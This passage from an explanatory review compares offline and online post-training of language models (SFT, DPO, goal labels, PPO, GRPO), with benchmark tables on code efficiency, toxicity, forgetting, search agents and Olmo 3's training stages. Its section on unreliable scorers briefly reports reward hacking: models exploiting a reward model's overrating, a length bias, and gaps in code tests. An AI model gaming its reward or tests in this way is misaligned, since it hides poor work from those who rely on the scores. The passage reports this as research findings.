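On HumanEval, four of the five models did worse after DPO than after SFT alone. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, all five did better. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, which means many of these differences amount to a few problems. DPO led to more efficient code than SFT for four models and tied with it for the fifth, even though the preference pairs were not based on running times.

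The pretrained versions had more room to improve. Llama 3 8B rose from 37.2% on HumanEval to 47.0% after SFT and 53.0% after DPO, but the instruction-tuned version had scored 61.0% before further training. The same training therefore improved the pretrained version but harmed the instruction-tuned one. This makes the baseline missing from Li and colleagues' work more important, because both their models were instruction-tuned.

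### Rewriting programs in several rounds

*Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and DPO with an online method on a related task. The model receives a program and its measured performance, writes a version that runs faster or uses less memory, and repeats this with the best version so far. Several of the researchers also worked on Mercury, so this is not fully independent evidence. Their new dataset, Venus, has 2,181 Python tasks for training and 300 for testing. It averages 106.6 solutions per task, which makes its rankings more reliable than Mercury's.

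SFT trained the model to turn slower solutions into faster ones, using 58,833 examples. DPO started from the SFT model and used 90,864 examples, each built from three sampled solutions. The middle one went in the prompt, and the best and worst formed the preference pair. DPO consistently did better than SFT, but both methods improved programs for the first few rounds and then levelled off.

The online method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several programs for each prompt and learn from how they compare when run. GRPO raised the pass rate from 47% to 62% and the combined time-and-memory version of the Beyond Score from 31% to 45%. Part of this gain may come from the GRPO model's earlier training on 2,071 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model.

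Three research teams trained models on good programs before applying DPO, and in most of their comparisons DPO led to more efficient code than SFT. A developer who wants to use DPO for code should probably train on good programs first. None of these studies compares DPO with goal labels.

### Labels for speed

The closest independent test of goal labels for code is the C++ study by Shypula and colleagues, in which written speed labels roughly doubled the average speed-up but lowered the share of correct programs. The researchers also compared the fastest program their model produced for each problem with the fastest human submission. The average speed-up was 9.64 times for the model and 9.56 times for the humans. The model's figure measures its best result over repeated attempts, so a developer would need to test the attempts and keep the fastest correct one.

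Li and colleagues also got faster code from labels, but without that loss of correctness. Rewriting a program to run much faster may be riskier than writing an efficient solution from scratch. A developer can reduce that risk by testing several attempts, but should still report the pass rate separately from the speed.

### How Mercury differs from a developer's log

Mercury's training solutions are all correct and range from slow to fast, with many solutions to the same task. Li and colleagues suggest that this range makes Mercury more favourable to offline methods than a more realistic setting would be. A log of programs written by a model would usually include failures and might contain no fast solution to some tasks. Labels would then have to indicate correctness as well as speed, which these experiments did not test.

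The tasks are also public, and Du and colleagues warn that a model may have seen them during earlier training, in which case its score would partly reflect memory. This could especially affect goal-conditioned models, because a request for high efficiency might help a model recall a fast solution it has seen. Testing the same models on problems published after their pretraining data was collected would show how much of the gain carries over to new tasks.

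## What generating new responses during training adds

In the Afterburner experiments, an online method improved programs well beyond the level where SFT and DPO stalled, but its model had also been trained differently beforehand. Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison by also running two online methods, PPO and Quark, on their toxicity and code tasks.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic share | Hours, toxicity | Pass rate on code | Beyond Score | Hours, code |
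|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.102 | 1.3% | 12.9 | 0.826 | 0.719 | 24.5 |
| Quark | 0.107 | 1.5% | 11.1 | 0.813 | 0.730 | 20.8 |
| Threshold goals, written | 0.115 | 1.9% | 8.1 | 0.777 | 0.714 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the top 25% | 0.139 | 3.2% | 7.6 | 0.723 | 0.563 | 11.6 |

On toxicity, written threshold goals achieved about two thirds of PPO's improvement over SFT. The remaining gap is about one and a half times the spread between PPO runs, so it is probably real but small. On the Beyond Score, written threshold goals were almost level with both online methods.

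The gap in pass rates is wider, with PPO ahead of written thresholds by 0.049, or about 13 of the 256 test tasks. The online methods solved more tasks, but their passing programs were slightly slower, averaging about 0.87 for PPO and 0.90 for Quark, compared with 0.92 for written thresholds.

Li and colleagues think the range of solutions in Mercury favours offline training, which would explain why the Beyond Scores are close. Mercury's lack of broken programs is consistent with the gap in pass rates, because offline training doesn't include the model's own bugs, while PPO runs each new program the model writes and uses the failures to train it.

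Running those programs takes time. Training with PPO took twice as long as training with written thresholds on code and 1.6 times as long on toxicity. Both tasks already have an automatic scorer, so a developer who had to build a reward model first would need even more time.

### Why fresh responses help

A log contains the mistakes that its source made, but a model's mistakes change as it trains. In the example by Yin and colleagues from the previous section, DPO could move 80% of the probability to a third program that wasn't in the training pair. An online method would generate that program in about four out of five attempts and make it less likely if it failed its tests. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), the main weakness of offline preference training is that comparisons collected in advance can miss failures that appear only in the model's own output.

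Fresh responses can also be better than anything in the log. The only logged answer to prompt G scored 0.20. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of writing a good answer to G. Eight attempts will include at least one good answer 57% of the time. If training on those good answers raises the model's chance to 20%, the next eight attempts will include at least one 83% of the time. Repeating the process can raise the chance further.

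This only works if the model sometimes succeeds. GRPO, the online method in the Afterburner study, subtracts the average score of a group of answers from each answer's score. With one correct answer in eight, the correct one gets +0.875 and the others get −0.125. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

Before starting online training, a developer can check whether it is likely to help by drawing eight answers to each held-out prompt from the offline-trained model and scoring them. An online method has something to reinforce if the best answer to a prompt is usually much better than the average, but probably has little if the eight are nearly always equally good or equally bad.

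### Changing how often the responses are refreshed

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes close to isolating the effect of generating new responses during training. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own answers, and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote those answers. In the offline version, the starting model wrote every answer. In the fully online version, they updated the copy after every training step.

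For maths, each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. For chat, a reward model scored several answers, and the highest and lowest formed the pair. These are the results, with GPT-4o judging the two chat benchmarks:

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 21.3% | 27.8 |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7% | 38.3% | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9% | not tested | not tested |
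| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 59.4% | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | not tested | 60.7% | 49.8 |
| DPO, every step | 58.7% | 60.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every step | 58.1% | 55.0% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of the online version's gain on MATH500 and 44% on AlpacaEval. The offline pairs came from the same starting model and the same scorer, so poor-quality logged data can't explain the difference. Lanchantin and colleagues cite a similar result from 2024, in which Xu and colleagues found that offline DPO performed worse than PPO. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* investigates why such gaps occur.

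In maths, generating new answers every 100 steps worked as well as generating them at every step. A team could therefore generate a batch of answers in parallel, train on it and then generate another, which is much simpler than running generation and training together. In chat, however, training was too unstable with new answers only every 100 steps. The experiments also cover only one starting model.

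Online training had its own problems. When training on maths, the model's next-token probabilities became concentrated on fewer options, and in some runs its answers became very short. When training on chat, its answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

#### When the scorer is unreliable

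Online training can do worse than offline training if the model learns to exploit the reward model. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared online and offline DPO using the same reward model. Offline DPO improved the model by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. *CroCo* attributes this to online training continually pushing the model towards whatever the reward model overrates. Offline training uses the reward model only once, to label the data, so the model can't search for responses that the reward model overrates.

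Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model for chat, and the online version performed much better than the offline one. How well the scorer judges responses on a given task probably matters more than whether it is a separate model. A test suite for code is harder to exploit than a reward model, though incorrect code can still pass if tests are missing.

A developer with no scorer can still make limited use of new responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* describes HyPO, which trains on logged pairs but estimates the KL penalty from new, unscored responses. The penalty is an average over the model's own outputs, so logged responses give a poor estimate of it. New samples show where the model has drifted, including towards text that no logged pair contains, but not whether that text is good.

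### Forgetting other skills

Some researchers argue that online training also damages skills outside the training task less. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* with a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In a second test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so a model that had only memorised the training rules would fail.

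Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy under the changed rules peaked at 17.52% early in SFT, then fell to 8.97% as SFT continued. PPO raised it to 15.38%, but with some loss of accuracy under the original rules. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy under the changed rules fell from 19.67% to 17.09% during SFT and returned to 19.66% with PPO. If SFT had gone on for too long, PPO could no longer restore the lost accuracy.

The experiment doesn't show that online training was necessary. Stopping SFT at its peak would have given Llama a higher score under the changed rules than the full sequence did, though its accuracy under the original rules would have been lower than after full SFT. The paper is also an unfinished draft that still contains notes between its authors, so its figures are provisional.

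Online training can also cause forgetting, even though it uses fresh responses. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat prompts with online DPO, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on maths first and chat second left it at 33.3%. Training on both together raised it to 57.3%, nearly as high as training on maths alone. In this case, the mix of prompts determined whether the model kept its mathematical ability.

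Offline preference training carries a similar risk. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tested models on ten benchmarks of general language ability and found that preference methods could cause some decline by the fifth pass over the data. With any method, the final test should include tasks absent from the training data.

### An offline agent that kept up

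Online training is especially expensive for agents, because each new attempt can involve many searches. Zhou and colleagues trained OffSeeker, their 8-billion-parameter research agent, with SFT and DPO alone. They compared it with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size that also had online reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, offline | WebExplorer, online |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 51.5 | 47.6 |
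| BrowseComp, Chinese | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent won on three benchmarks, and their averages are 35.9 and 36.2. But they also learned from different data, with 33,000 recorded attempts for OffSeeker's SFT and about 13,000 for WebExplorer's. The result suggests that a larger offline dataset can make up for the lack of an online stage, but it doesn't show that an online stage would add nothing to OffSeeker.

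Comparisons of the same agent before and after online training give mixed results. WebSailor-v2, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp and from 66.0 to 74.1 on GAIA. DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp but gained 3 points on XBench.

Zhou and colleagues also tried online training on an 8-billion-parameter agent. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, so 50 steps would take roughly 17 to 25 hours. They estimate that search calls alone cost more than $2,918 for WebExplorer's online training and $4,300 for DeepDive's. They assume 15 searches per attempt and leave out failed or exploratory runs.

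### Combining the stages

Developers can combine several kinds of training. The reasoning versions of Olmo 3 were trained with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO on pairs from a stronger and a weaker model, and then online reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. During reinforcement learning, software compared mathematical answers with a reference, ran tests on code and checked whether responses followed formatting instructions, while a language model scored the chat answers. The recipe is still in use, and *WildTrace* (2026) reran all three kinds of training on Olmo 3's public data to study whether outsiders can detect what a model trained on.

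*Olmo 3* reports what happened when the developers left out stages for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. These are averages over ten benchmarks:

| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points to SFT, and reinforcement learning added another 1.4. Each result comes from one run, so the 0.8-point difference between the middle two rows is weak evidence that DPO is better than reinforcement learning. Each stage also used different data, so the gains can't be credited to the training methods alone. Further SFT on the preferred answers, mentioned in the section on building pairs, lowered an earlier version's average from 70.3 to 64.5, a larger change than any of these gains.

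The averages hide large differences between skills. This table gives scores after each stage for two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning first:

| Benchmark | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, RL | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
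| LiveCodeBench (code) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |

Reinforcement learning improved maths, code and instruction-following, where software can check the answers, but both models lost some of DPO's gains in chat and factual recall. When the developers continued reinforcement learning on the Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps, its IFBench score rose to 68.1 and its AIME score to 78.1, but its AlpacaEval score fell to 69.1, the same as after SFT. A developer who adds an online stage for one skill should therefore keep measuring the others, and may want to stop before the target skill levels off.

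Generating the answers took most of the computation. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, 20 groups of processors generated answers while 8 did the training, and those 8 spent three quarters of their time waiting. The 7-billion-parameter model used about 14 times as much computation for generation as for training. Its reinforcement learning took 15 days at first, and 6 days after the developers improved their software. Stopping the 7-billion-parameter model after DPO would have avoided reinforcement learning and kept 2.6 of the 4.0 points it gained after SFT, although other models would still have had to generate the answers for the DPO pairs.
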